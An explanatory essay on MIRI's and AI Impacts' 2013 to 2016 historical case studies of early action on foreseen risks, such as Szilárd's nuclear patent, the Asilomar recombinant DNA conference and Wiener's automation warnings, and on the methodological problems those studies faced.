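# Case studies of early action on anticipated technological risks: the MIRI and AI Impacts research, 2013 to 2016, and what followed

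## What the studies asked and who carried them out

Between 2013 and 2016, two closely linked research groups in Berkeley, California, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and AI Impacts, studied people in history who had foreseen a dangerous technology and tried to do something about it. The groups wanted to know whether it helps to act on such a forecast years before the technology exists. One case was the physicist Leó Szilárd, who in 1934 patented the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that set off further reactions. Another was the February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where a group of mostly scientists wrote safety guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, DNA made in a laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms.

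MIRI had a practical reason to ask. When it introduced its first findings in 2013, it described its own research as preparation for AI-related events "at least a few decades away". A group preparing that far ahead cannot wait decades to learn whether its work was useful, but it can study people who were once in a similar position and whose outcomes are known.

Early action is work on a risk that begins long before anyone expects the risk to arrive, though the studies did not all require the same lead time. Sinick (2013), in *Can we know what to do about AI?*, collected cases of people who predicted something at least ten years ahead and let the prediction guide what they did. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, required both the prediction and the start of action to come at least fifteen years before the expected event.

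### The groups and the researchers

MIRI's stated mission was to ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact". Most of its effort went into mathematics and computer science. MIRI (2015) argued that testing alone could not show a smarter-than-human system to be safe, and that its designers would also need to understand how it searched for solutions and why the search should yield only acceptable ones. MIRI wrote in its FAQ that the goal was important and difficult enough to make it "prudent to begin work at an early date". MIRI was therefore taking early action itself, and discouraging historical findings would have counted against its own research programme.

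Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director in 2013, started the historical work as a modest side project just as the institute was turning away from research of this type. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, from October 2013, he told a group of sceptical outsiders that at the start of the year he had shifted MIRI's focus from strategy research (the study of how AI might arrive and what to do about it) to technical research. He thought nobody else would make the technical progress, and other organisations had taken over much of the rest.

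Muehlhauser gave the 2013 work to Jonah Sinick and asked him to develop an objection to MIRI's mission, that nobody can know so far ahead what to do about AI. Sinick had earlier corresponded with GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, about insecticide-treated bed nets, and had published the correspondence. He and MIRI adopted the same method, working by email, and MIRI promised in advance to publish the whole exchange with minor editing. The promise made it harder to bury an unwelcome finding, but it could not correct for the choice of cases. Muehlhauser and Sinick had brainstormed the original list together.

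Katja Grace, described on the title page of her Asilomar report as a MIRI research assistant, wrote the longer studies that followed. By April 2014 she was working on the nuclear case. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, she asked Wellerstein, who researches Cold War technology and government secrecy, what Szilárd had meant his patent to achieve. She described the interview as part of MIRI's investigation into "early efforts to avert predicted problems".

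That same year Grace and Paul Christiano, a frequent collaborator of MIRI's, founded AI Impacts. The group says it grew out of an experiment in using structured arguments to rank philanthropic causes, and then narrowed to AI. It aimed to answer questions about the future of AI that bear on decisions people have to make now. The two groups remained closely linked. MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015) reported that MIRI had received a donation for the site and had moved the old content to a sturdier one, and AI Impacts' wiki lists MIRI as the project's home.

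### The five publications

The work appeared in this order:

- 4 September 2013: MIRI published Sinick's initial findings on how well people can plan for events decades away.
- 12 September 2013: MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* gave his initial findings on how governments had dealt with earlier dangers. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine whose abilities are roughly as broad as a person's.
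- 30 June 2015: MIRI released Grace's report on the Asilomar conference, 67 pages long.
- 7 October 2015: MIRI released Grace's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, 72 pages long.
- August 2016: AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* listed four past efforts that look something like present work on AI risk.

The questions varied by publication. The planning post asked how far action taken now can have predictable good effects on AI-related events decades later, and which factors separate successful long-range plans from failures. The post on policy-makers was about the people who will be in office when the danger comes. If governments can be relied on to handle AGI well, others have less reason to prepare, so MIRI wanted to know what the historical record implied about how much effort to put into AI risk rather than other concerns. MIRI published both posts when Sinick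 had looked at only a few cases, because it wanted early criticism, and said in each that it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

The 2015 reports were narrower, each covering one episode. People already cited Asilomar and Szilárd as success stories, and Grace's first job was to check whether the stories were true. Both cases had been on the list Muehlhauser and Sinick drew up in 2013. Sinick had looked briefly at Szilárd's patent and set it aside because he thought MIRI was unlikely to learn much from it, and he had not yet investigated Asilomar when MIRI published his initial findings.

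The three parts of Grace's Asilomar report cover how closely the conference resembled efforts to prepare for AI, how successful it was, and what else people working on new risks might learn from it. For the comparison, she used six features that Alexander Berger of GiveWell thought made AI safety work look unpromising. She drew on published histories and on interviews with Berger, with the conference organisers David Baltimore and Paul Berg, and with George Church, a Harvard geneticist who did not attend but had been in the field since about that time. MIRI published the interviews alongside the report and warned that nobody had separately vetted the report's conclusions. It gave the same warning in *New report*, the notice that accompanied the Szilárd study.

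Some people had suggested that AI safety efforts share a set of features that very few successful efforts have had, and will therefore probably fail. AI Impacts pointed out that such successes could be rare either because many people have tried and failed, in which case pessimism may be justified, or because hardly anyone has tried. Telling these apart requires a list of attempts that includes the failures, and AI Impacts started one. It assessed only how well each case matched the set of features and left the question of success for later.

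Its entries also cover smaller units than the 2015 reports. The history of the first nuclear weapons is one episode containing several efforts, meaning separate attempts by a person or group to reduce the danger. AI Impacts made separate entries for Szilárd's patent, his campaign to keep nuclear research secret, and the letter about atomic bombs that he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939. It relied on Grace's Szilárd report for the facts about the patent and the secrecy campaign, and took its six features from her Asilomar report, so its judgements are not an independent check on hers.

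### Four questions about success

Saying that an early action "worked" can mean several things, and much confusion about these cases comes from mixing up these meanings. Suppose that in 1950 an engineer examines a new lining for water pipes and concludes that it will leach poison into the water after about twenty years. She persuades her town council to ban it.

Whether her forecast was right depends only on whether the lining begins to leach around 1970, and towns that installed it will find out. The answer is less clear if she gave odds. If she had put the chance of poisoning at one in five, safe water in 1970 would not prove her wrong. Grace makes this allowance for scientists who urged caution about a danger they thought unlikely, since a large enough catastrophe is worth guarding against even at low odds. But she adds that people who rated the danger lower made the better forecast.

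Whether the forecast was reasonable depends only on what the engineer could have known in 1950, not on what happened in 1970. If samples of the lining leached in her laboratory, she had good grounds for the forecast, even if conditions in real pipes later turned out to prevent leaching. She was only guessing if her reason was that she disliked the manufacturer, even if a town was poisoned twenty years later.

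One of the four things to establish is whether the action achieved its immediate aim. She wanted a ban, so she achieved her aim if the council passed it and the plumbers obeyed. This is usually the easiest of the four to establish, because councils keep minutes, but it is also the weakest evidence of whether anybody was better off.

Did the action change the final outcome? Suppose copper pipe became so cheap in 1952 that no one in the town would have bought the new lining anyway. Then the ban protected nobody, even though the forecast was right, the evidence was good and every plumber complied. The ban would also have protected nobody if the lining had been harmless, but we could still ask whether it would have kept the water clean had the lining been poisonous. Grace asks this second question about Asilomar. The answer would help people planning precautions today, because it would show whether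 a precaution was well designed or useless even if the danger never existed.

A decision-maker and a historian will care about different answers. Someone deciding whether to act on a warning cannot know if it will come true, but can learn from past cases whether warnings with similar evidence tended to be sound, and whether similar measures tended to reduce the harm when the danger was real.

### Terms for judging past cases

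The counterfactual effect of an effort is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. In the pipe example, the price of copper matters because it determines what the town would have done if the engineer had kept quiet. Nobody can observe that directly, but an investigator might look at similar towns that passed no ban. There is no such comparison for the Second World War, so a claim about how much Szilárd slowed the German bomb project has to rest on argument about what the Germans would otherwise have done.

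A reference class is the set of past cases treated as similar enough to a new case to inform a judgement about it. The engineer's warning belongs both among warnings about building materials and among warnings from lone experts whom the industry ignored. Those two sets may have very different track records. Much of the work in the MIRI studies was deciding which cases belonged in the class. MIRI excluded geomagnetic storms, disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field that can damage satellites and power networks, because the expected losses were far too small to compare with those from AGI.

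Choosing cases because of how they turned out, known as selection on the outcome, distorts any success rate computed from them. A collection of famous warnings will contain many that came true, since people tend to forget the others. A reader raised this problem as soon as Sinick posted his first list in July 2013, objecting that many of the cases were known "because of their prescience or impact", so the ratio of successes to failures among them was "almost meaningless". The project's reply was that "meaningless" seemed too strong and that the research was not simply counting successes and failures. That is a fair defence of studying the reasons behind success and failure, but it doesn't justify quoting a success rate. Grace met a similar problem within a single case. She found that the main actions around Asilomar largely met their immediate goals, but she had picked those actions after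 the fact for being important, so their success was perhaps to be expected.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a past forecast or decision as more obvious than it was, once the result is known. The engineer's laboratory samples look like an obvious warning if the town's water turns out to be poisonous, and like flimsy grounds for a scare if it stays clean. The bias most affects judgments about whether a forecast was reasonable, which are the judgments historians most need experts to help with. When Grace asked whether the scientists of 1975 should have known better, every expert she could interview had lived through the forty years of experiments that followed.

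## The 2013 investigations of long-range planning and of policy-makers

The planning study grew out of a question from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If we conclude that a future AI might not be friendly to humans, he asked, "how on earth should we act" on that conclusion, given how little we know about AI? On 15 June 2013 Muehlhauser emailed Sinick and proposed that they make this objection as strong as they could before Muehlhauser tried to answer it. Their exchange, *Can we know what to do about AI?*, runs from that day to 14 August.

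By then Aaronson had explained that his doubt came from his belief that AI was probably several centuries away. He said that if he gave significant weight to AI arriving within a few decades, his views about the most pressing tasks would almost certainly change. Muehlhauser thought there was still an objection worth developing, so he reworded it to ask how anyone can know now what to do about AI, even if it is somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of this century.

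He then put forward a proposition, P, which historical cases might support or undermine. P holds that it is very hard to push a specific distant event in a good direction by highly targeted action today. The action might have no lasting effect, miss its target or backfire. If P is true, it counts against the mathematical research on "Friendly AI" that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was pursuing, and might instead favour broad measures, such as better decision-making institutions, that would help people handle whatever crisis came. P is narrower than the claim that planning ahead is useless, so someone who accepts it could still want to train more doctors before the next epidemic without knowing which disease will cause it.

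### The list of cases

Muehlhauser's first email included a paragraph that he and a co-author, Anna Salamon, had cut from a draft paper because they had no time to check it. The paragraph presented Szilárd, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius and the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen as people who had reasoned usefully about the future with little data. These three cases therefore entered the study as supposed successes. Muehlhauser and Sinick came up with the rest by brainstorming.

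Sinick posted the list in July 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many readers were interested in AI risk, under the title *Can we know what to do about AI?*. The right-hand column shows how far he got with each case.

| Date | Case | What Sinick read or did |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius's prediction of man-made climate change | Wikipedia |
| About 1935 | Szilárd's attempts to keep his patent secret from Germany | Named no source |
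| 1950–1980 | Efforts to win the Cold War decades later, such as more education for gifted children | A brief look |
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener's warning about the dangers of AI | One paper by Wiener, an article about him and some other sources |
| 1972 | *The Limits to Growth*, a book on unchecked population and economic growth | Most of the book |
| 1975 | WASH-1400, Rasmussen's study of nuclear reactor safety | Named no source |
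| 1975 | The Asilomar conference | The Wikipedia article and its references |
| 1978 | China's one-child policy | Wikipedia; named no other source |
| 1980 | A Ford Foundation think tank in India | Emails to two people |
| No date | Deliberate long-term efforts to produce revolutionary technologies | Nothing |
| No date | Long-term computer security research | Nothing |

The plan was for Sinick to read briefly about each case, after which he and Muehlhauser would decide whether it deserved more research. Some of these first readings were very quick. On Saturday 22 June, Sinick sent his verdicts on Arrhenius, the reactor study and Szilárd within about an hour and a half, and that afternoon Muehlhauser agreed that the reactor study and Szilárd needed no more research.

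### *The Limits to Growth*

Sinick reversed his verdict on the one case where he read most of the main source. *The Limits to Growth*, which Donella Meadows and three colleagues published in 1972, sold 12 million copies, according to Sinick's *Notes on “The Limits to Growth” and surrounding material* (2013). At first he thought the authors had missed the obvious point that people switch to substitutes when a resource runs short. On 22 June he added that the authors had all been about thirty or younger, as far as he could find out, and that two had not finished their doctorates. He told Muehlhauser that he felt comfortable calling the investigation complete.

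Muehlhauser disagreed, replying that unless they knew what the analysis had got right and wrong, they could only guess how age and prestige affect a person's ability to predict. Two weeks later Sinick had read most of the book and found a long discussion of substitution in its fourth chapter. According to that chapter, even unlimited resources would not remove the problem, because exponential growth in their use would cause exponential growth in pollution unless people curbed it. Curbing pollution gets far more expensive as the remaining amount approaches zero, and enough pollution could cause society to collapse. Sinick now thought that both critics and defenders had seriously misrepresented the book, which he said "doesn't look naive even in retrospect".

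He may have been a little generous the second time. He described the book's scenarios as thought experiments and its core claim as conditional, and the conclusions reproduced in Wikipedia's *The Limits to Growth* do begin conditionally: if present growth trends continue unchanged, the world will reach its limits within a hundred years. But they also call a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industry the "most probable result" of that. By contrast, the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil (2005), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, wondered why people had made such a fuss about a book so full of truisms, including the claim that exponential growth in material consumption cannot last. If Smil is right, the book avoided error partly by saying things that nobody disputed.

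Later data could not settle much by 2013 either. Graham Turner had found in a 2008 paper that the book's projections were accurate so far. Vipul Naik, who advised Sinick informally, pointed out that a model's projections can be modest for the next few decades and bold for the distant future, so early accuracy is weak evidence for the bold ones.

The book is in any case a poor test of P, because it discusses remedies only in theory and recommends no policies. Sinick's notes mention a plan to look for policies that other people had based on it, but his emails report no findings. His change of mind matters more for how much to trust the rest of the study. He had stopped investigating the book because of its authors' ages and an argument he wrongly thought they had overlooked, and several of the other verdicts are based on no more reading than he had done at that point.

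### Arrhenius on the warming climate

Arrhenius worked out how the Earth's temperature depends on the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and Sinick found that scientists still use the same equation. His forecasts about people were much worse, as he did not foresee how widely they would burn fossil fuels. He expected significant warming to take about 3,000 years, according to *Svante Arrhenius is the First to Predict the Possibility of Man-Made Global Warming* on the reference site History of Information. He also thought warming would be good for humanity.

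Sinick concluded that the case counted against the usefulness of predicting the far future. People largely ignored Arrhenius, but if they had burned more fuel to get the benefits he promised, they would have done more harm than good. No one did this, so Sinick was judging a hypothetical policy. Still, the example shows that someone can understand the physics of a distant problem and draw the wrong policy from it.

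Sinick stressed that these were surface impressions and said three days later that he would go deeper into the case, but the emails contain nothing further on it. One reader on LessWrong objected that Arrhenius had been doing ordinary science, finding out how the climate works, which tells us little about forecasting things that do not exist yet. Sinick thought the case was still a weak argument that prediction is possible. Another reader said that a single case known only from surface impressions should barely change anyone's mind, and Sinick toned down his wording. The paragraph that Muehlhauser and Salamon had cut also contained a mistake. It credited Arrhenius with predicting, to within 2°C, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, but a reader pointed out that the doubling has not happened yet, so his prediction can only be compared with modern models.

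### Wiener's warnings about automation

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, acted on his forecast that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a slump that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". In the mid-1940s he tried to interest union leaders, without success. On 13 August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, introducing himself as someone with a long-standing interest in automatic machinery and its social consequences (Wiener 1949, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). Reuther was more responsive than the others, but the coordinated planning that Wiener wanted never happened.

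In *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, Sinick (2013) granted that Wiener was right about the near term. From the 1960s, more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs to automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. But overall unemployment rose only from around 6 per cent when Wiener was writing to around 7 per cent in later decades, compared with 20 per cent in the Great Depression.

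Sinick thought Wiener had failed to absorb ordinary economics, and he illustrated the missing idea with an example from Yudkowsky. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour to make and a bun takes one, so that thirty units of labour produce ten of each. A machine then halves the labour needed for a hot dog. Some of the hot-dog makers can move to making buns, so that everyone still has work and the same thirty units of labour produce fifteen of each.

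Sinick thought Wiener relied on one argument that felt strong to him when he should have weighed many weaker ones. Wiener could have asked why other people did not share his worry, or studied how earlier inventions had affected employment. Sinick called him a "hedgehog", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for a forecaster who looks at everything through one big idea. Wiener also warned in 1960 that machines might carry out badly specified instructions too fast for anyone to stop them. This warning is much closer to MIRI's concern, but Sinick found it too vague to check.

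Several readers thought Sinick had been unfair. One preferred a different measure, the share of American men who were working or looking for work, which had fallen from 87.5 per cent in 1950 to 70 per cent. Sinick answered that more men were now studying or living into retirement, and that more wives had jobs. Another objection was harder to answer. Wiener had forecast what would happen when machines could do the work of an average human brain, and so far they had mostly replaced muscle. If machines could do any job an average person can do, and more cheaply than a person can live, displaced workers would have no other jobs to move to. A reader who had gone to Wiener's own writings found no date for the forecast and little sign of urgency, only a few letters to union officials. Sinick accepted that these writings showed less urgency than the article he had relied on, and said he had not gone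 deeper because he thought the case had little relevance.

The same verdict caused a sharper argument when MIRI published its summary in September. The summary included Sinick's impression that Wiener had not changed his views much in response to incoming evidence. When a reader asked what the evidence was, Sinick no longer remembered, and he conceded that he might not have had good reasons for the remark. His best guess was that it came from a strong prior, a belief he held before looking at the case, that people generally do not seek out and try to understand other points of view.

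The reader replied that a project set up to gather evidence should not report its author's priors as findings. There was even slight evidence for the opposite view, since Wiener no longer mentioned unemployment when he wrote about the social effects of automation in 1960. Sinick said that justifying every statement in such a long exchange would have taken too long. The reader answered that this statement was one of the main conclusions about Wiener.

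Sinick then argued that the dispute made little difference. Wiener's case does not show that predictions about AI are impossible, whether he was wrong because he reasoned badly or was not wrong at all. Sinick was right about that, but MIRI had also published the stronger claim that better habits of thought would probably have given Wiener substantially better predictions, even at the time. That claim does depend on Wiener having reasoned badly and been wrong.

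### The cases Sinick set aside

Rasmussen's reactor study, produced for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated one core-damage accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Sinick (2013), in *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, noted that the 1979 Three Mile Island accident came after only about 500 years of operation. If the estimate had been right, the chance of an accident that early would have been about 2.5 per cent. A reader thought the world's reactors had by then run for a total of 1,000 to 1,500 years, which would raise the chance to between 5 and 7 per cent. Sinick suggested that the Chernobyl disaster could show that Three Mile Island was not a fluke if both had the same cause, but readers told him they did not. Rasmussen's report mentioned tidal waves, the cause of Japan's 2011 nuclear disaster, but it filled 21 volumes, and somebody could have picked out that one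 passage afterwards.

None of this affected his reason for dropping the case. Many people were already worried about reactors when Rasmussen began, and his report made a huge number of small technical predictions, whereas MIRI was interested in a few large ones.

Szilárd's secrecy did not impress Sinick, who thought the forecast behind it was too easy. He wrote that anything that releases a huge amount of concentrated energy can be a weapon, and that a Jewish refugee from the Nazis did not need much foresight to keep one from them. He would have been more impressed if Szilárd had filed his patent secretly years before the Nazis took power. Sinick cited nobody from the 1930s who found the danger obvious, so it may have seemed more obvious to him in hindsight than it was at the time. He also did not ask whether the secrecy had worked, which matters more for P than how clever the forecast was.

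Sinick dropped the Cold War as a case study because he could not tie any particular programme to the outcome. He thought education and research probably did a lot of good, but that much of that good would have had nothing to do with the Cold War. He also reviewed a LessWrong post by Kaj Sotala about scientists who had worried about the uses of their work. The early modern scholars John Napier and Robert Boyle might have delayed weapons by thirty years or more by concealing what they knew. But there were few scientists then, and Sinick believed that in a modern field somebody else would soon make the same discovery. The campaigns against dangerous weapons in Sotala's post concerned immediate threats, so they were not long-range planning.

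China's one-child policy was certainly a targeted intervention, but Sinick could not tell whether it had done good or harm. Births per woman fell from 5.9 in 1970 to 2.63 in 1980 and then to 1.63. About three-quarters of that fall had happened by 1980, only two years after the date he listed for the policy. He weighed any economic gain against human rights violations and a surplus of men with poor prospects of finding wives. He guessed that the policy was bad on balance, called his grounds "very superficial", and expected the answer to stay unclear however long he worked on it.

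The Ford Foundation story would have been the most encouraging, but Sinick could not confirm it. The economist Lant Pritchett had told GiveWell that the foundation set up a think tank in India ten years before the financial crisis of 1991. By his account, it seemed to achieve nothing until the crisis, when most of the key officials turned out to have absorbed its ideas. India recovered quickly, a gain that Pritchett put in the trillions of dollars. When Sinick asked for sources, Pritchett knew of no papers and said that he had heard the story from people involved. Another researcher did not reply. Even if true, the story would not refute P, because the think tank, as Pritchett described it, spread general ideas about economic liberalisation. That is closer to the broad preparation that P does not rule out.

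Very few of these cases tested P. A proper test needs someone who took a specific action aimed at a specific distant event, and an outcome that an investigator can trace to that action. Wiener's letters led to no policy, and nobody could trace the effects of the one-child policy. The best evidence for P may have come from the background reading. Sinick found in Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* that people predict better when they can quickly check their guesses against results. Weather forecasters can do this constantly, and their success made him more hopeful about predicting several decades ahead. But someone who acts now on an event decades away doesn't get that practice.

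### How policy-makers handled earlier dangers

The second study was about governments. Muehlhauser had already raised the question in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, where he listed the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War among the issues that elites had handled badly. The study took up the first two and left the third for later, so it began partly from known failures. Sinick himself had expressed optimism, according to *Elites and AI stated opinions*, Muehlhauser's survey of views on the question.

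To decide which cases were relevant, they drew up six ways in which a past event could resemble the invention of AGI. MIRI called the list preliminary:

- AGI may become a major threat at a time that is hard to predict.
- The world may have very little experience of it by then.
- A good outcome may depend on difficult coordination around the globe.
- Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
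- Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
- Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people all over the world.

This is a different set from the six features that Grace used in 2015, which describe attempts to reduce a risk.

Climate change did badly on the last two points. Its harms fall mostly on poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers have less personal stake in preventing them. Sinick put the typical loss at about 20 per cent of GDP a year for the poorest people, and he cited an estimate that warming would cause only 13 per cent of deaths from hunger, malaria and extreme weather up to 2085. Only unlikely, extreme climate change could compare with AGI, and even then few qualified scientists seemed to expect anything worse than some regions starting to become uninhabitable. Geomagnetic storms failed on size alone. The highest estimate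 of their damage was $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis had cost Americans about $13 trillion.

Hardly any past danger is large enough to pass such a test for anyone who expects AGI to threaten human extinction. The test also excluded the best-known example of governments responding slowly to a scientific warning, based on MIRI's own view of how large the risk from AI is.

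The eradication of smallpox, completed in 1979, was a partial match. It required worldwide coordination against a disease that still killed about 2 million people a year in 1966. Rich countries had good reason to help, since the United States alone spent about $100 million on routine vaccination in 1968. But smallpox had been around for millennia, and several countries had already eliminated it within their borders. Most of the preparatory work was done before the global campaign began, and the campaign used methods that governments had already tried.

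The financial crisis was the only case from which Sinick drew a real conclusion, and he based it on a single book, *After the Music Stopped* by Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve. The match was imperfect because financial crises are not new, preventing this one would have required national rather than global coordination, and hardly any lives were at stake. But the crisis hurt most businesses and workers, apparently including many people in power, and they still failed to foresee it and work together to prevent it.

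Two of the reasons also seemed likely to apply to AI. Senior officials were overconfident and gave too little weight to unlikely disasters, and some of them ignored Brooksley Born's warning about excessive borrowing. No existing agency was responsible for other dangers, so everyone could leave them to someone else. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal with AI risk successfully. A reader on LessWrong added that people had been making money before the crisis and did not want to stop. The reader expected systems just short of AGI to be very profitable too.

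Sinick barely started on three other cases. Experts disagreed so much about cyberwarfare that he would have needed dozens of hours to form a view. On chlorofluorocarbons, the industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer, he summarised the first hundred pages of one book. MIRI thought governments might have acted surprisingly quickly on these chemicals, though people disputed whether they had acted quickly enough.

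He also found many poor decisions before and during the Cuban missile crisis. Even if the chance of all-out nuclear war was only 1 per cent, he argued, leaders' behaviour was evidence that they would not handle AI well, because they had every personal reason to avoid such a war. MIRI described this as a guess and asked readers not to take it too seriously without a more thorough investigation. The study reached provisional verdicts on two failures but none on its most promising success, so its pessimistic lean is hard to interpret.

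### What readers said about the choice of cases

The reader who called the planning list's ratio of successes to failures "almost meaningless" still thought that systematic differences between the two groups could be interesting. Sinick asked what selection effect the reader had in mind. Another reader compared listing successful predictions to picking out ten coin flips that landed heads and announcing ten heads in a row. When MIRI's summary appeared, someone suggested avoiding the selection problem by choosing a field, searching a database with fixed keywords, and studying the first hundred long-term predictions that come up, whether or not they came true.

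Sinick and Muehlhauser had no such rule, and Sinick's replies to other suggestions show how much depended on his judgment. He was doubtful about asteroid tracking because he wanted cases that involved more speculation. He set aside laws with delayed effects because the people who write them have clear precedents. He said another proposal seemed irrelevant but admitted, "I have trouble placing my finger on why". A reader suggested the choice of Constantinople as an easily defended capital, describing it as possibly the most successful targeted nudge to the distant future in history. Sinick thought it was too long ago. The reader answered that age should not matter if the question is whether humans can carry out long-term plans at all.

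A reader of the policy-maker study argued that nuclear weapons were by far the best comparison, because they came from a new scientific insight, a country could develop them in secret, and the first to succeed gained a large advantage. The reader conceded that the world was already at war when they were developed, which was the main difference.

### What remained unfinished

Sinick closed the planning exchange on 14 August with four emails sent in 34 minutes. He had not investigated asteroid deflection, long-term computer security or deliberate attempts at scientific breakthroughs. He had used Tetlock's categories to judge Wiener, but he knew them from Silver's book and had not read Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*.

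MIRI named other cases it had not yet examined, including the Green Revolution, the history of cryptography and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. Eric Drexler's early work on nanotechnology might have been the most useful of them for testing P. Drexler's warning may have backfired on him. In Muehlhauser's rough account, his 1986 book mentioned a "grey goo" disaster, the public became frightened, and researchers who feared for their funding then kept him from having much influence over the American nanotechnology programme.

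The policy-maker study had its own list, which included the Iraq War, nuclear proliferation, pandemics and the mistakes that get dictators deposed. Recombinant DNA was on both lists, and Grace examined it in the first of her 2015 reports.

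## The six features used to compare past efforts with AI safety work

Grace compared past efforts with present work on AI safety, whereas Sinick had compared past dangers with the invention of AGI. Her six features came from a conversation in which she and Christiano discussed Berger's doubts with him. MIRI published notes from the conversation as "Alexander Berger on early responses to future risks", which Grace cites as Berger, Christiano and Grace (2015).

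GiveWell advised donors on where to give, so it had a practical interest in whether such work could succeed. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), its staff had discussed the topic informally for several years. The field was still tiny. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had an annual budget of about $1 million, and Elon Musk had recently donated $10 million for research grants.

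Grace wanted to find out whether AI safety efforts were "unrealistically ambitious", so she picked six features that make them look that way. All six are therefore handicaps, and the list omits anything that might make the work easier. A past effort could share all six features with AI safety and still differ in some way that decided its outcome, such as taking place during a world war.

### What each feature means

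Grace defined each feature in a sentence, and two efforts help illustrate the definitions. In July 1974, a committee of leading molecular biologists called for a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, on some recombinant DNA experiments. In 1914, H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel about a world with nuclear weapons, which he may have meant as a warning.

| Feature | Definition | An effort that has it | An effort that lacks it |
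|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The predicted event is relatively unlike earlier problems | Szilárd's 1934 patent | The smallpox campaign, against an ancient disease |
| Low scientific concern | Highly credentialed, credible scientists are not very worried | Szilárd's 1934 patent | The 1974 moratorium |
| Complex prediction | The prediction is relatively complicated, for example more so than the basic physics of climate change | The 1974 moratorium | Burning less coal because of Arrhenius's equation (nobody did) |
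| Specificity of solution | The response is useful only against the predicted problem | The 1974 moratorium, which held up promising research | Training more doctors before an epidemic |
| Low feedback | The response is a single attempt, with few chances to learn whether it is working | Wells's novel | The smallpox campaign, which followed successes in several countries |
| Early action | People predict the event and start to act at least fifteen years before they expect it | Wells's novel, probably | The 1974 moratorium, on experiments already in prospect |

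### Why the features should lower the odds

A complex prediction can go wrong at more points. If a forecast has five steps, and each is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has only a 33 per cent chance. One fear about recombinant DNA was that a bacterium given DNA from an animal virus would end up in the human gut. Judging that risk required bacteriology, virology and epidemiology, and Grace thought the people in the debate probably did not have all the expertise they needed. Multiplying the probabilities along one sequence can mislead, though, because a danger that could arise in many ways may be likely even if each way is improbable.

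When good scientists are not worried about a risk, the simplest explanation is that there is little to worry about. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace that Szilárd's colleagues were neither fools nor unimaginative when they ignored his idea in the mid-1930s. Szilárd's patent assumed a nuclear process that nobody then knew to exist. Low concern also makes it harder for a forecaster who is right to act, because the people best able to do the research and persuade a government are not helping.

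Novelty makes a risk harder to forecast and to respond to, because people have no record of how often similar warnings came true and no remedy that worked before.

Specificity is different because a narrow measure may work better than a broad one if the danger is real, but does nothing otherwise. If a forecast has a one-in-five chance of being right, and a narrow measure would work half the time when it is, the measure has a one-in-ten chance of doing any good. Better laboratory hygiene would have some value even if the forecast were wrong, because laboratories also handle natural germs. Grace also expected people to adopt generally useful solutions more often. Specificity is the feature closest to the 2013 proposition P, which was about highly targeted action.

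Feedback lets people correct their mistakes, but they get little of it when a problem occurs only once or when a single failure would be unbearable. Grace pointed out that they can sometimes measure something related to the risk before the problem occurs. Suppose we fear that climate change will stop the ocean current that keeps Europe warm. If we are confident that the risk depends on the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, we can track that amount to learn whether our policies are helping, even if the current never slows.

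Starting early on a problem lowers the odds of solving it only if people have to commit to a plan before they learn enough, or if the work they do in the first years is useless later. An engineer who worries in 1950 about the water pipes of 1970 doesn't know what people will make them from, and her remedy may suit a material that nobody uses. But she has twenty years to find this out and change her plans, so she would surely rather start then than two years before the pipes are needed.

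### Few attempts or many failures

AI Impacts pointed out that a shortage of successful efforts with the six features supports pessimism only if it exists because most such efforts fail, rather than because people rarely make them.

If people have made 20 such efforts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, we should expect two successes. We should also expect two from 200 efforts with a 1 per cent chance each. The difference would matter a great deal to a donor. If every effort cost $10 million, the size of Musk's donation, each success would cost an average of $100 million in the first case and $1 billion in the second.

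Counting the successes barely helps to distinguish 20 efforts that each had a 10 per cent chance of success from 200 that each had a 1 per cent chance. The probability of exactly two successes is 29 per cent in the first case and 27 per cent in the second. Counting the failures would distinguish them, since we should expect about 18 in the first case and 198 in the second, but people forget failures. If historians had recorded both successes and only one failure in eleven, the 200 efforts would leave a record of 2 successes and 18 failures. An investigator who trusted that record would calculate a success rate of 10 per cent, ten times the true rate.

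Finding no successes would not prove much either, because five attempts that each have a 10 per cent chance of success will all fail 59 per cent of the time.

Grace found one hint that attempts might be rare. She asked Wellerstein whether he knew of other people who had predicted a problem many years ahead and done something useful about it. He said that at the end of the Second World War many people predicted "push-button" war with nuclear-tipped rockets, but did little about it except invest in the technology. This is only one example, and the people he described expected such wars fairly soon.

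Even a reliable figure of 1 per cent would not show that the six features caused the failures. Reducing a large risk may be so hard that efforts without the features fail just as often. Checking this would require success rates for efforts with and without the features, which neither Grace nor AI Impacts set out to collect.

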